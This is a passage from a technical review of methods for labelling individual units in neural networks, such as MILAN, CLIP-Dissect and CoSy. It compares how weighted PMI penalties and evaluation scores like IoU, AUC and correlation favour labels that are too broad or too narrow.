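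A weighted sum also can't express that two concepts must appear together. If a unit responds only to dogs in snow, a sum with any positive weights for "dog" and "snow" still predicts some activation for a dog on a beach. The logical formula "dog AND snow" states the condition exactly.

### Hierarchies of concepts

Other tools take their levels of breadth from an existing hierarchy. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses WordNet to add broader concepts such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal" to ImageNet's classes. For each concept, it finds the regions of the network's feature maps that matter most to that concept and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them from other regions. It then estimates how much each unit contributes to the classifier, alone and in combination with other units.

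In VGG-19, a convolutional network, neuron 445 contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues conclude that it captures both general and species-specific features, but the scores alone don't establish this. Every canine is also a carnivore, a mammal and an animal, so a neuron that responded only to canines could help to recognise all these categories. To tell whether "animal" is too generic, one would need to check whether the neuron responds to animals that aren't canines. Its reported contribution to "bird" is better evidence that it responds more widely.

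Dreyer and colleagues use a hierarchy only after labelling the units. Three of the units that their ResNet uses to recognise an ox have labels related to horns, which appear under "head" within "body parts". A reader can start with the broad groups and open only the relevant ones, while the original labels stay just as specific. The groups make a long list easier to search but don't correct labels that are too broad or too narrow.

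### The cost of several labels

With five ranges and three concepts in each, a unit's full description can contain 15 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng object that such a description is hard to understand, particularly because the concepts interact through logical operators. Their own descriptions of ResNet-50 units average between four and five concepts and predict activations on new images better than single labels do.

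In La Rosa and Gilpin's user study, participants took a median of about 30 minutes to answer 30 questions, each about one formula and its images. At roughly one minute per formula, checking one formula for each of the ResNet-18's 512 units would take about 8.5 hours, and checking five per unit would take about 43 hours. Leaving out the default labels would reduce the 43 hours to about 31.

The strongest activation range is probably enough for a quick search through a layer. The weaker ranges matter more when someone wants to conclude that a unit does not respond to something, or plans to delete the unit. A label based on neuron 136's strongest activations would describe it as a snow detector and omit its response to dogs, which deleting the neuron would also remove.

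## Scores that penalise common descriptions

Calculating IoU requires knowing which images a label fits. Tools that write free-text labels usually lack this information, so they use a model that estimates how likely a person is to describe the images in a given way. The most likely description is often general, so some tools penalise common descriptions.

### Why the likeliest description tends to be general

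Suppose 100 people each describe the same set of dog pictures. Thirty write "animals", ten write "dog faces", and the other 60 write "puppies", "snouts" or one of many other phrases. "Animals" is the most likely description, although most people write something more specific. It is also a safe choice for a captioning model that can't distinguish dogs from foxes in the pictures.

Captioning models also favour phrases that are frequent in their training text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, tested a model trained on everyday photographs with human captions. They took the five most common captions, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and paired them with photographs they didn't describe. For 73% of photographs, the model gave at least one of these false captions a higher probability than at least one caption a person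 had written for that photograph. This shows that a familiar phrase can outweigh the content of the picture, although the condition is fairly easy to meet, because each photograph has five human captions and some may be unusual.

Chatbots also tended to give overly generic answers. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a chatbot on film subtitles and asked it "How old are you?" It ranked "I don't know" well above "Twenty-five". They attribute this partly to the training data, in which "I don't know" is very common and each informative reply is rare.

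### Pointwise mutual information

Both groups correct for this with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). For a description $d$ and a set of images $E$, it is

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d),$$

where $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these images with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability of $d$ when the images are unknown. A phrase that people use for almost everything may have a high $p(d \mid E)$, but its $p(d)$ is about as high, so its PMI is close to zero.

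By Bayes' theorem, PMI also equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$. The last term is the same for every description, so the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes these images most probable. PMI therefore tends to favour narrow descriptions. "Animals" could refer to pictures of dogs, fish or birds, so it gives any one set of pictures a low probability, while "dog faces" rules out most of the alternatives.

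Unfortunately, ordinary fluent sentences also have a high $p(d)$. Li and colleagues found that the penalty could lead to ungrammatical replies. The usual remedy is to multiply the penalty by a weight $\lambda$, which gives *weighted pointwise mutual information* (WPMI):

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

A weight λ of 0 gives plain captioning and a weight of 1 gives full PMI. In between, maximising WPMI is equivalent to maximising $(1-\lambda) \log p(d \mid E) + \lambda \log p(E \mid d)$. The weight therefore balances how likely people are to write a description against how well it singles out the images. There is no standard value, and when Wang and colleagues searched for the best weight for each combination of captioning model and language model, the results ranged from 0.1 to 1.

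### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN, the tool introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, applies WPMI to units in vision models. It has four steps:

1. Find the 15 images that activate the unit most, and mark the regions where its activation is above the 99th percentile.
2. Use a captioning model, which takes all 15 marked images together, to find 50 descriptions with a high $p(d \mid E)$.
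3. Estimate $p(d)$ for each of the 50 with a language model that sees no images.
4. Rank the 50 by WPMI with a weight of 0.2, and keep the best.

Both models learned from descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected for about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people saw the 15 marked images, and each summarised everything in the marked regions in one sentence. In MILAN, $p(d)$ therefore estimates how often people would use a phrase for units like these, which can differ from how common the phrase is in English.

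Li and colleagues point out that this kind of reranking depends heavily on the variety of the candidates. If all 50 are variations on "animals", changing the weight will not produce "dog faces".

### The effect of a weight of 0.2

Suppose the 50 candidates for a dog unit include "animals", with $p(d \mid E) = 0.3$ and $p(d) = 0.1$, and "dog faces", with $p(d \mid E) = 0.1$ and $p(d) = 0.005$. Their scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

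| Weight | "animals" | "dog faces" | Chosen label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain captioning) | −1.20 | −2.30 | animals |
| 0.2 (MILAN) | −0.74 | −1.24 | animals |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.35 | dog faces |
| 1 (full PMI) | 1.10 | 3.00 | dog faces |

The choice changes at a weight of $\log 3 / \log 20$, or about 0.37, so MILAN would keep "animals".

A weight of 0.2 penalises common descriptions only weakly. "Dog faces" is 20 times rarer than "animals", which helps it by a factor of only $20^{0.2}$, or 1.8, while "animals" is three times as likely for these images. To overcome a threefold disadvantage, a description would have to be $3^5 = 243$ times rarer. The penalty therefore matters mainly when two descriptions are about equally likely for the images. Hernandez and colleagues introduced the weight because full PMI discourages common words such as "the" and tends to produce disfluent descriptions,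 so a higher weight would have risked making the descriptions less fluent.

### Rare wording and narrow meaning

MILAN never checks a label against images that leave the unit inactive, so it doesn't measure precision. In the example, MILAN penalises "animals" because people often write it, regardless of whether pictures of cats and horses activate the unit.

A rare phrase can be as broad as a common one. "Fauna" fits the same pictures as "animals", so it has the same coverage and precision, but it gets a smaller penalty. With exact probabilities, the smaller penalty would not give "fauna" a higher score, because people would rarely write "fauna" for these images either. If "fauna" were 200 times less likely than "animals" both for these images and overall, the two words would have the same PMI, and "fauna" would score lower at any penalty weight below 1.

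The probabilities are estimates, however, and a small error matters much more for a rare phrase. The correct value of $p(d \mid E)$ for "fauna" here is 0.0015. If the captioning model estimated it as 0.02, the PMI of "fauna" would rise to $\log 40$, or 3.7, and "fauna" would score higher than "dog faces" at full weight.

For a picture of giraffes, Wang and colleagues' penalty mainly replaced "group" with "herd", a rarer word that adds little. In other cases it added useful detail, such as by replacing "sign" with "no parking sign".

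They also propose a measure of rarity that counts images instead of words. The uniqueness of a concept is the share of images that don't contain it. Trees appear in 28,186 of their 113,287 training images, so "tree" has a uniqueness of 0.75. This measure is closer to breadth as defined here, since "fauna" and "animals" would get the same value. But a concept's uniqueness is the same for every unit, so it can't show whether a label is too broad for a particular unit.

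### Agreement with human annotators

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by using BERTScore to compare its labels with human descriptions of the same units. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "dog" and "puppy" count as a close match. For each test, they trained MILAN on the other networks' units. The table's last column gives the average agreement between people who described the same unit.

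| Network and training images | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN | Between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 | .25 |
| AlexNet, Places | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 | .27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 | .21 |
| ResNet, Places | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 | .17 |

The best evidence that the penalty helps is the comparison between MILAN and plain captioning, which uses the same captioning model without the penalty. The penalty raised agreement in all four networks, though by only .01 in one. The scores for logical formulas are less informative, because a list of concepts joined by operators doesn't resemble a sentence a person would write.

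MILAN's labels match the annotators' descriptions more closely than those descriptions match one another. This may be because people choose different details, and a short label can be fairly similar to all their descriptions. For one unit, the three descriptions were "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". "Animal legs" would resemble all three, but the third describes a smaller set of images than the others, and BERTScore can't show which description is right.

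You also can't tell from a low score whether a label is too broad or too narrow. In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) retrained MILAN on part of the data and reported BERTScore's precision and recall separately. Precision, which measures how closely the words in MILAN's labels match words in the human descriptions, averaged .53. Recall, which measures the match in the other direction, averaged .43. MILAN thus tends to leave out things that the human descriptions include, which is consistent with its labels averaging 2.7 words and the human descriptions 4.5.

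Leaving words out of a label can make it broader or narrower. "Cars" is broader than "red cars", but "towers" is narrower than "towers and mountains". In one of Fauzulhaq and colleagues' examples, the human description lists mountains, a double bed and the Eiffel Tower, among other things, and MILAN's label is "Towers".

Even perfect agreement would show only that a label suits the 15 images the annotators saw. Kopf and colleagues object that these images may not represent the unit's overall behaviour. If they don't, the human description may itself be too specific. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

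### Opposite complaints about MILAN

Most of the evidence against MILAN concerns labels that are too general. Hernandez and colleagues list the sea-life unit's label, "similar color patterns", among its failures, and attribute such vague descriptions to concepts missing from the training data. Oikarinen and Weng report in *CLIP-Dissect* that a version of MILAN trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus unit in a scene classifier "vehicles".

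The largest set of examples comes from *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024), which labelled 512 units in the last layer of a CLIP image encoder. MILAN gave 168 of them, about a third, the label "text". GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, gave the same units a variety of narrower labels. Many named the specific word that activates the unit, and one referred to video games.

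"Text" may be true of most of these units, but it doesn't distinguish them from one another. MILAN penalises common descriptions, but its language model estimates $p(d)$ from seven other networks, in which text units may be much rarer, so the penalty doesn't reflect how common the label is in this one. Even a correct estimate might not have changed many labels, because the penalty has a weight of only 0.2.

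GPT-4V's labels could be too narrow, though. Hoang and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit and showed GPT-4V only the 36 that looked most alike. Suppose a unit responds to all kinds of text, and 40 of its 100 images are screenshots of video games. The 36 most similar images could then all be screenshots, and the label would refer only to games.

Zaigrajew and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that MILAN's descriptions are too narrow. They don't include MILAN in their experiments, so they haven't tested this claim.

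There is some support for it in Hernandez and colleagues' own appendix, which shows randomly chosen labels next to human descriptions.

| Human description | MILAN's label | MILAN's label is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| noses | Dog noses | narrower |
| green animals and plants | Grass | narrower |
| fruit, insects, food | Food | narrower |
| red colored objects | Orange and red objects | broader |
| heads and balloons | Faces of things | vaguer |

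These examples show that MILAN makes both errors, but there are too few to show which is more common. In some of the narrow labels, MILAN named only one of several things the person listed. Its tendency to write short, familiar phrases may therefore explain both errors. A short phrase tends to be too generic for a unit with one specific concept and incomplete for a unit with several.

### CLIP-Dissect's score

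CLIP-Dissect uses a related score to choose from a list of words, without training on human descriptions of units. For each image, it converts CLIP's similarity to every word on the list into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that a word $t$ describes a unit's set of top images $B_k$ is the product of its probabilities for the individual images:

$$p(t \mid B_k) = \prod_{x \in B_k} p(t \mid x).$$

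A single bad match can lower a product drastically, so words that fit every image in the set score higher. SoftWPMI, the version Oikarinen and Weng prefer, penalises bad matches less. It uses the top 100 images and gives each a probability of belonging to the set, falling from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth. A complete mismatch therefore multiplies the score by 0.002 to 0.03 instead of by almost zero.

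MILAN and CLIP-Dissect differ most in how they estimate $p(t)$. MILAN uses human text, while CLIP-Dissect averages $p(t \mid B_j)$ over all the units in the layer. In CLIP-Dissect, a word is therefore common if it fits many of the layer's units, however often people use it. If a third of the units in a layer responded to text, CLIP-Dissect would heavily penalise the label "text".

SoftWPMI gives this penalty a weight of 1. The score then depends only on the unit's share of the word's total fit across the layer:

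$$\log \frac{p(t \mid B_k)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} p(t \mid B_j)},$$

where $C$ is the set of units in the layer. Suppose ten units respond equally to all dogs. Each has at most a 10% share of the fit for "dog". If one of them happens to have more poodles among its top images, it might have a 40% share for "poodle", which then beats "dog" even though "poodle" fits the images less well. The label would distinguish the unit from its neighbours but would be too specific.

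Oikarinen and Weng compared scoring rules on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct labels are the class names. One rule, *rank reorder*, compares the images' ranking by activation with their ranking by CLIP similarity and does not penalise common words.

| Scoring rule | Similarity to class names, 20,000 common words | Exactly correct, class names as candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
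| Rank reorder | 0.49 | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 0.53 | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 0.53 | 95.0% |

With the word list, which mixes general and specific words, plain WPMI did better than rank reorder, but it did slightly worse when all the candidates were class names. One would expect this if the penalty helps mainly by ruling out general words. The rules differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

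Plain WPMI was tuned on output units, where 28 images and a weight of 0.6 gave the best results. The correct labels for these units are all as narrow as a class name, so the tuning may have favoured a stronger penalty than hidden units need. Oikarinen and Weng found that their labels for hidden units usually fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label.

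### How the word list limits breadth

CLIP-Dissect can't choose a label narrower than the narrowest suitable word on its list. The average similarity of its labels to the class names fell from 0.53 with the 20,000 most common English words to 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.42 with 3,000, probably because the names of particular animals and objects are rarer than general words and appear only on the longer lists. The default list also contains only single words, so it has no entry for "dog faces" or "spoked wheel". Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, but found the search slow and the results inconsistent.

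Adding narrow words to the list also lowers the probabilities of broader ones, because the probabilities for each image add up to 1. If "poodle" is added, it takes probability away from "dog" and "animal" on every picture of a poodle, although all three words are true. If the list contained only class names, a hidden unit that responds to all dogs would have to be labelled with a single breed.

CLIP-Dissect can choose the wrong word even from a long list. It labelled one early unit "zebra" when the unit was probably detecting stripes, although "stripes" was on the list and was the label it gave a unit in another network. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such errors to objects that often occur together with the real concept. CLIP scores the whole picture, and a picture of a zebra fits "zebra" at least as well as it fits "stripes".

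## Which evaluations favour broad labels and which favour narrow ones

Oikarinen and Weng could see from the images that "zebra" was the wrong label for a stripe detector. Nobody can check the images this way for thousands of units, so researchers score the labels instead, and some scores give high marks to labels that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this bias, covering the evaluations used in 19 earlier studies.

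Their framework treats almost every evaluation as a comparison of two lists of numbers: the unit's activation on each probing image, and how well the label fits each image. Evaluations differ in the score used to compare the lists, the source of the second list, and the probing dataset. The second list can come from human annotations, paid raters, a model such as CLIP, or the prompts used to generate images. The probing dataset should not overlap with the images used to choose the label.

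### Ratings of top-activating images

In the most common test, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits each one. The score is the share of these images that the label fits. If the images shown are the active set, this is the label's coverage. The test doesn't include inactive images, so a label that also describes them gets no lower a score.

Some studies instead ask for one rating for the whole group of images, which Oikarinen and colleagues regard as a less precise way of asking the same question. Raters could mark a label down for being vague, but La Rosa and Gilpin's participants hardly did so when the label was "bird" and the pictures showed particular species.

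The ratings favour generic labels for the displayed images. They can also fail to detect that a label is too specific, because they do not cover weaker activations.

One of the main reasons the method is popular is that raters have to judge only a few images per unit. Most other scores require knowing whether the label fits every image in the dataset.

### Halving and doubling a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues check which scores are biased by altering a unit's correct label in two ways. In the missing labels test, each image that fits the label has a 50% chance of being counted as not fitting, which makes the label too specific. In the extra labels test, they count random other images as fitting until the label covers about twice as many as before, which makes it too generic.

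A useful score should fall in both cases. For a set of units $K$, they calculate how often it does:

$$\frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \mathbb{1}\left[s(a_k, c'_k) - s(a_k, c_k) < -0.001\right].$$

Here $a_k$ is the list of unit $k$'s activations, $c_k$ records which images fit the correct label, $c'_k$ is the damaged version of $c_k$, and $s$ is the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets counts a unit only if its score falls by more than 0.001. A score passes if more than 90% of units are counted in each of the two tests.

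The tests covered real units from image and language models, as well as simulated ideal units that are active exactly when a concept is present. The real units included hidden units, for which the "correct" label is the best one available. The table shows the results for real units.

| Score | What it measures | Fell when the label was halved | Fell when it was doubled | Labels it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
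| Coverage | share of active images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | generic |
| Balanced accuracy | average of coverage and the share of inactive images that don't fit the label | 98.7% | 53.7% | generic |
| AUC | chance that the label fits a random active image better than a random inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | generic |
| Correlation, top-and-random | correlation on a sample in which half the images are top-activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | generic |
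| Precision | share of the label's images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | specific |
| Inverse AUC | chance that a random image that fits the label activates the unit more than one that doesn't | 52.8% | 100.0% | specific |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | average activation on images that fit the label, minus the average on the others | 59.8% | 99.3% | specific |
| WPMI | fit to the active images, minus a penalty for common labels | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
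| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 93.7% | 99.8% | neither |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 93.6% | 99.8% | neither |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against coverage | 95.6% | 99.5% | neither |
| Cosine similarity | cosine of the angle between the two lists | 99.5% | 99.3% | neither |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between the two lists | 99.4% | 99.9% | neither |

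The score that INVERT maximises and calls AUC is called "inverse AUC" here, because it measures how well the unit detects the label's concept. The table's plain AUC measures how well the label predicts the unit, and it has the opposite bias.

In the halving test, precision fell for only about half of the units because random omissions don't change it on average and only raise or lower it for a given unit by chance.

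Plain accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests. Most images neither activate a given unit nor fit its label, and these images largely determine both scores.

The results don't depend much on how many images are removed from or added to a label. On the last layer of a vision transformer, Oikarinen and colleagues also removed a quarter or two-thirds of the label's images, and added enough to make the set a third larger or three times as large. The five scores at the bottom of the table passed in every case.

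Passing is a necessary condition for a good score, not a sufficient one, because the tests don't cover the choice between two poor labels.

### The effect of rare activation

Most of the failures occur because units usually activate on few images and concepts usually appear in few. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images, and its label fits exactly those 100. Broadening the label to fit 200 images adds 100 that don't activate the unit, so precision and IoU both fall from 1 to 0.5. But 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive images still don't fit the label, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

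Narrowing the label so that it fits half as many images has a similarly small effect on MAD. If activations are 1 or 0, the average on images that fit the label is still 1. The 50 active images that no longer fit join 99,900 inactive ones, so the average on the remaining images rises from 0 to 0.0005.

In the simulations, the loss depends on *activation frequency*, the fraction of images on which the unit is active. These are the average drops in rescaled score for an ideal unit.

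| Score and change to the label | Active on about 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IoU, doubled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC, doubled | 0.76 | 0.084 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 |
| Balanced accuracy, doubled | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.0051 | 0.0005 |
| IoU, halved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse AUC, halved | 0.17 | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| MAD, halved | 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |

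AUC works well for a unit that is active on half of the images. But for a unit active on 0.1% of them, doubling the number of images the label covers lowers AUC by only 0.0008, less than the margin of 0.001, while IoU still falls by 0.5. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because their training pushes features to be active rarely.

The margin makes the failures look more alike than they are. Coverage doesn't change when an ideal unit's label doubles in size, so no amount of data would reveal the error. AUC falls by 0.0008, so it would still rank the correct label first if measurements were perfect, but noise can easily hide a difference that small. The margin is also lenient at higher frequencies. At a frequency of 1%, a fall of 0.0051 in balanced accuracy counts as a success.

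Cosine similarity penalises overly broad and overly narrow labels equally when activations are either on or off, because it equals $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}$. Correlation is nearly the same when both the unit and the concept are rare. Starting from a perfect label, halving the set of images it covers reduces coverage to 0.5 and doubling the set reduces precision to 0.5, so either change lowers the score from 1 to about 0.71. For common units, correlation penalises broad labels more. When a unit is active on about half of the images, doubling the set lowers the correlation by more than twice as much as halving it.

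### Top-and-random samples and WPMI

Correlation passes when researchers calculate it on the whole dataset but fails on *top-and-random* samples, which are common in work on language models. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. If the unit is active on 0.1% of inputs, the doubled label wrongly fits another 0.1%. The 25 random inputs have about a 2.5% chance of including any of these wrongly labelled inputs. The simulated score fell in 2.7% of cases, close to this estimate.

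They think this bias explains why the language-model labels that Huang and colleagues tested scored high on such samples but had much lower F1-scores. The bias can explain the labels' imperfect precision, but not directly their even lower coverage, because a score that favours generic labels should lead to high coverage. Coverage may have been lower because the sample focuses on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and labels can fit those but miss weaker activations.

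How strongly WPMI penalises broad labels depends on its penalty weight $\lambda$. Doubling the number of images a label covers doubles its average probability across the dataset, which raises the penalty by $\lambda \log 2$ for each active image, however rarely the unit is active. In one experiment on the last layer of a vision transformer, this doubling lowered the WPMI score for 99.7% of units, but in another on the same layer it lowered the score for none. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the second result to poor settings, such as a small weight, and advise against using WPMI because the right settings are hard to know in advance.

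### Broader and narrower words from WordNet

In their WordNet check, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced each class name with the smallest category above it, or each category with its largest subclass, instead of adding or removing images at random. They call the results "essentially identical".

The same scores pass and fail with real broader terms, but the figures differ. AUC fell for 52% of units instead of 17%, and balanced accuracy fell for 65% instead of 0%. Both percentages are still far below the 90% mark.

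The size of real categories probably explains some of the difference. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so doubling the size of an ideal unit's label lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, which is under the margin. A category of three classes lowers it by 0.001, and a larger one by more. The score may have crossed the margin more often simply because many WordNet categories contain at least three classes. The score would still be a poor guide to breadth, since a label ten times too large would lower an ideal unit's score by only 0.0045.

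### Units whose correct labels are known

The researchers also checked whether the scores can identify correct labels. They took units with known functions, mostly from the last layers of classifiers, and scored every pairing of a unit with a label from a list. They used AUPRC to measure how consistently correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. A perfect AUPRC is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

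| Score | Average AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |

The scores that passed both tests rank highest, but precision does almost as well as F1 and IoU. Most incorrect labels on such a list are unrelated to the unit, like "teapot" for a dog unit, and precision easily rules those out. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well a score identifies the right subject than of how well it identifies the right breadth.

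Correlation and cosine similarity have an advantage over F1 and IoU because they use the activations themselves. F1 and IoU need a threshold that divides images into active and inactive, which discards information. It is also hard to find one threshold that works for every unit.

However, cosine similarity is sensitive to adding a constant to a hidden unit's activations. This is a serious flaw because the next layer can cancel the constant out, so it makes no functional difference. In a network that identifies birds, Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all the activations of units trained to detect named concepts. The AUPRC of cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while that of correlation stayed at 0.89.

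The constant makes cosine similarity favour extremely generic labels. For an ideal unit that is active on 1% of images, we can compare the correct label with one that fits half of all images, including every image that activates the unit.

| Label | Cosine, original | Cosine, after adding 1 | Correlation, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correct | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| fits half of all images | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

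Adding the constant makes the unit's activation at least 1 on every image, so its list of activations resembles any label that fits a large share of the images. Correlation removes the constant by subtracting the averages first.

These results come mostly from output units and other units trained to match a named concept. Hidden units may behave differently, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking. They are more confident about the halving and doubling tests, because the effect of rare activation follows from the formulas and applies to any unit.

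### Tests on generated images

A label in free text may have no annotated photographs to test it on. CoSy, the method of Kopf and colleagues, generates them:

1. A text-to-image model generates images from the label.
2. The network processes these images along with a control set of real photographs, typically drawn evenly from the classes it was trained on.
3. Two scores compare the unit's activations on the generated images with those on the control photographs.

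One score is inverse AUC, again under the name AUC. It gives the chance that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The other is a version of MAD,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the average activations on the generated images and the control photographs, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values hardly affect it, while MAD shows how much more strongly the unit responds.

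The method depends on the generated images resembling real ones. Kopf and colleagues compared two image generators and five prompts on 50 ImageNet classes, using CLIP to measure how similar the images were to real photographs. The most detailed prompt did best with Stable Diffusion XL, which became their default. Prompts for close-up pictures suited objects, and more general ones such as "photo of" suited scenes. Output units responded slightly more strongly to generated images of their class than to real ones, but the ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

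CoSy then scored output units with their true class names and with random ones. In a ResNet-18, the true names had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for the random names. CoSy can therefore clearly distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one. But this check doesn't test breadth, because a random class name is not a broader or narrower version of the correct one.

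In a comparison of labelling methods, label quality varied widely, and labels were generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones.

### Why generated images favour narrow labels

Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, and the control set has 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show dogs. Generated images of poodles activate the unit as strongly as generated images of all breeds, so "poodle" and "dog" both get an AUC of about 0.995. If the unit responds slightly more to poodles, "poodle" scores higher than "dog". "Animal" gets an AUC of only about 0.60 if one in five of the generated animals is a dog and the unit responds to the others no more than to photographs without dogs.

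CoSy heavily penalises a label that is too generic but does not penalise one that is too specific, because it tests whether images of the label activate the unit, not whether the label covers the images that activate the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues say the scores were chosen because the test treats every control photograph as a negative example, although some show the concept. In this example, the test counts 100 real dogs as negatives. With 50 generated dogs, the correct label could reach an IoU of at most 50/150, or 0.33, because the real dogs would count as false positives. Its AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.995.

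This is a reasonable defence of AUC and MAD, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept it. When a large share of the positive examples may be unlabelled, missing labels should not affect a score. But a score that is unaffected by accidental gaps in the data is also unaffected by real gaps in what the neuron's label covers. They conclude that such tests are useful only together with another kind of test.

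The image generator can also bias the scores. If its pictures for "animal" are mostly of dogs and cats, a unit for pets will respond to nearly all of them, and "animal" will look more accurate than it is. The scores' bias towards specific labels may therefore be weaker for words that the generator depicts narrowly.

### Combining two tests

Precision and coverage need different images, so one solution is to measure them separately. Huang and colleagues did this for language models. They estimated precision on newly generated text and coverage on existing text, using a model to identify which passages fit the label, and combined the two into an F1-score.

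For vision models, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining ratings of top-activating images, which measure coverage, with a test of precision on generated images. Both are already in common use, and each detects the errors that the other misses. In the dog example, "animal" would have perfect coverage but a precision of 0.2, giving an F1 of 0.33. "Poodle" would have perfect precision, but if a tenth of the dogs were poodles, its coverage would be 0.1 and its F1 0.18. "Dog" would have an F1 of 1.

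The combination works only if the ratings include more than the strongest images. If the top 15 all happened to be poodles, "poodle" would also have a perfect F1.

They also suggest having a model judge every image, including the control photographs, instead of relying on the prompts. Real dogs in those photographs would then count as dogs, and researchers could use correlation or IoU. They raise the possibility of combining AUC with inverse AUC, as F1 combines coverage and precision.

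### A crowdsourced study of all activations

Until recently, human studies had measured only coverage or something close to it. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used paid raters to estimate correlation across all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Having three people judge every photograph would cost about $600 per label, so they developed two ways to reduce the number of judgements.

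One is to choose the photographs carefully. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 180 will contain no example of it 84% of the time. The researchers instead use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well the label fits each photograph. They then choose photographs in proportion to

$$|\bar{a}_i \cdot \bar{c}_i|,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the unit's activation on photograph $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is SigLIP's estimate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. They mix this with random selection, which has a weight of 20%. Photographs that activate the unit strongly and seem to fit the label are the most likely to appear.

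Top-and-random sampling also over-represents images that strongly activate the neuron, but each judgement is weighted to correct for its image's chance of selection. An image that was ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The weighting removes the bias towards generic labels, and the sampling reduces the number of images needed about 13-fold.

The researchers also need fewer ratings because they account for raters' mistakes. In a trial, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, a rater judging 50,000 photographs for a concept that appears in 50 would wrongly mark more than 11,000 as containing it. Majority voting helps, but not enough when the concept is rare. If 5% of the photographs shown contain the concept and two of three raters say it is present, those two are right only 15% of the time. If all three say so, they are right 66% of the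 time. Using these probabilities instead of a yes or no cuts the number of ratings about threefold. The researchers can also replace the 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

With both techniques, evaluating a label costs $2.16, which covers 180 photographs with three raters each. The study compared five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, for $2,160 in total. Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations was restricted to one concept per unit. MAIA is a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to summarise what the top-activating images have in common. The table gives correlations averaged over the two networks, as reported in *Beyond Top Activations*.

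| Method | Human ratings only | Human ratings with SigLIP's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.112 |

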